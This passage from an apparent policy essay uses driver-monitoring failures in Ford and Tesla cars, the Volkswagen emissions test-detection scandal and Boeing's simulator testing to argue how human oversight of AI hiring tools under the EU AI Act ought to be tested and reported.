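| Holds a phone at the top of the wheel | Can record this as watching the road | Must detect it |

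The San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a monitor built to these criteria would probably have warned him more often. It might still not have saved the other driver, because the San Antonio driver had already received two warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and went back to the screen after both.

According to ArcaMax, Ford replied that drivers are always responsible for adjusting their speed to the conditions. That is true in law, but Ford also designed the monitor that classified this driver as attentive. Two American organisations had rated BlueCruise favourably against other manufacturers' systems, so a good rating did not rule out either weakness.

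### Approval before sale in Europe

Since July 2026, all new cars in the EU must have a system that warns distracted drivers. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, sets separate rules for driver-assistance systems. It requires the car to monitor whether drivers have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, and to escalate its warnings if they do not. Before approval, assessors examine the manufacturer's safety documentation and test the car on a track and on public roads. The manufacturer must also monitor the system in use and report safety-critical events to the authority.

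This is far more than Annex VI of the AI Act requires for a hiring tool. An assessor can look away from the road and time the warning, and another assessor can repeat the test, but this shows only that the warning appears. The assessor would need to test drivers who have used the system every day for six months to learn whether the warning brings back their attention.

The two approaches have handled the same product differently. In March 2026, the American regulator stepped up an investigation of 3.2 million Teslas that already had Full Self-Driving, and planned to examine how well the system detects poor visibility and what warnings it gives the driver (NHTSA, 2026). The Dutch authority was then still reviewing Tesla's application for approval, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. European drivers had to wait longer, but the authority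 could ask for evidence before millions of people were using the system.

The European rules may also become more permissive. In January 2026, UN delegates endorsed changes that let cars overtake without the driver's confirmation, including with hands off the wheel on motorways. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, calls the technology risky in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). A further draft from April, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), clarifies the rules on disengaged drivers and would let cars omit reminders to hold the wheel at up to 130 km/h on roads similar to motorways. The driver's eyes would then be the main evidence of attention, and the Ford crashes show that a monitor can easily misread them.

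### Cars that recognised the test

Prior approval failed badly in the diesel emissions scandal. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagen models emitted up to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its software detected the official laboratory test and reduced emissions properly only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software.

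European authorities had approved these cars, and so had the American environmental regulator, which certifies emissions before sale, although no American regulator does the same for crash safety. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but the cars behaved differently on the road. The EU later added road tests to the approval procedure and gave the Commission the power to test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

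The ranking company could get a similarly misleading result without cheating, because its twelve testers knew about the planted errors. To avoid the diesel mistake, an authority would have to measure catch rates at employers' offices as well as in the provider's trial.

### Lessons for testing AI oversight

Providers need evidence for the reaction time they assume, and an average is not enough. The draft AI standard has a clause on the reaction timeframe, which a provider might fill in with a single number. Suppose the overseer of an electricity grid has 20 seconds to stop a wrong command. An average reaction time of 12 seconds looks safe, even if one in ten overseers takes 25 seconds and reacts too late. Providers should report how many overseers reacted within the available time, and include the slow ones.

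Boeing's simulator test also suggests that the ranking company would do better to plant a whole fault, with all its effects appearing together, than a single misread date in an otherwise tidy file. A faulty update could misread the dates on 150 applications at once, fill the screen with warnings about missing work history and push dozens of strong applicants down the list. Recruiters might notice 150 errors more easily than one, or they might dismiss the warnings as a glitch. The company would have to test them with the faulty update to find out.

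The Ford crashes show the risk of measuring attention by something easy to record. If a screen withholds each score until the recruiter opens the application, a recruiter in a hurry can open and close it without reading it, much as the San Antonio driver glanced at the road.

Tests should also involve people who use the system as customers do. The NTSB cites a study in which drivers who were supposed to hold the wheel were warned for letting go every 3.2 miles on average. In another study, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer. The owner's manual forbids this, but users may not follow it, just as they may not follow the ranking company's recommendation to spend three minutes on each application.

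Airline pilots are a less useful model than drivers for most AI overseers, because pilots hold licences, practise emergencies in simulators and usually fly in pairs. If manufacturers can misjudge how people with that much training will react, providers should be more cautious in their assumptions about recruiters who have watched a half-hour video. Drivers are closer to the typical overseer, since most receive no special training in their car's automation. However, drivers' failure rates don't apply directly to recruiters either, because recruiters have minutes rather than seconds to react and can usually correct a wrong rejection the next day.

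AI oversight also lacks much of the recording and independent investigation that exposed these failures. Flight recorders preserved every movement of the stabiliser, and independent investigators could compare those movements with Boeing's safety assessment. Wrongly rejecting a job applicant leaves no physical evidence, and no public body is responsible for reconstructing how a recruiter came to approve the rejection.

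Even where companies must report incidents, the data can be misleading. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes and other incidents involving driver assistance, about 85% of the American total, while no other car maker reported more than 99. Tesla reported more partly because its cars send crash data to the company automatically. Ford learned of one of its two fatal crashes from a post on a message board and of the other from the investigators. If AI authorities compared providers by the number of incidents they report, a company that carefully logged its overseers' mistakes could look worse than one that never checked for them.
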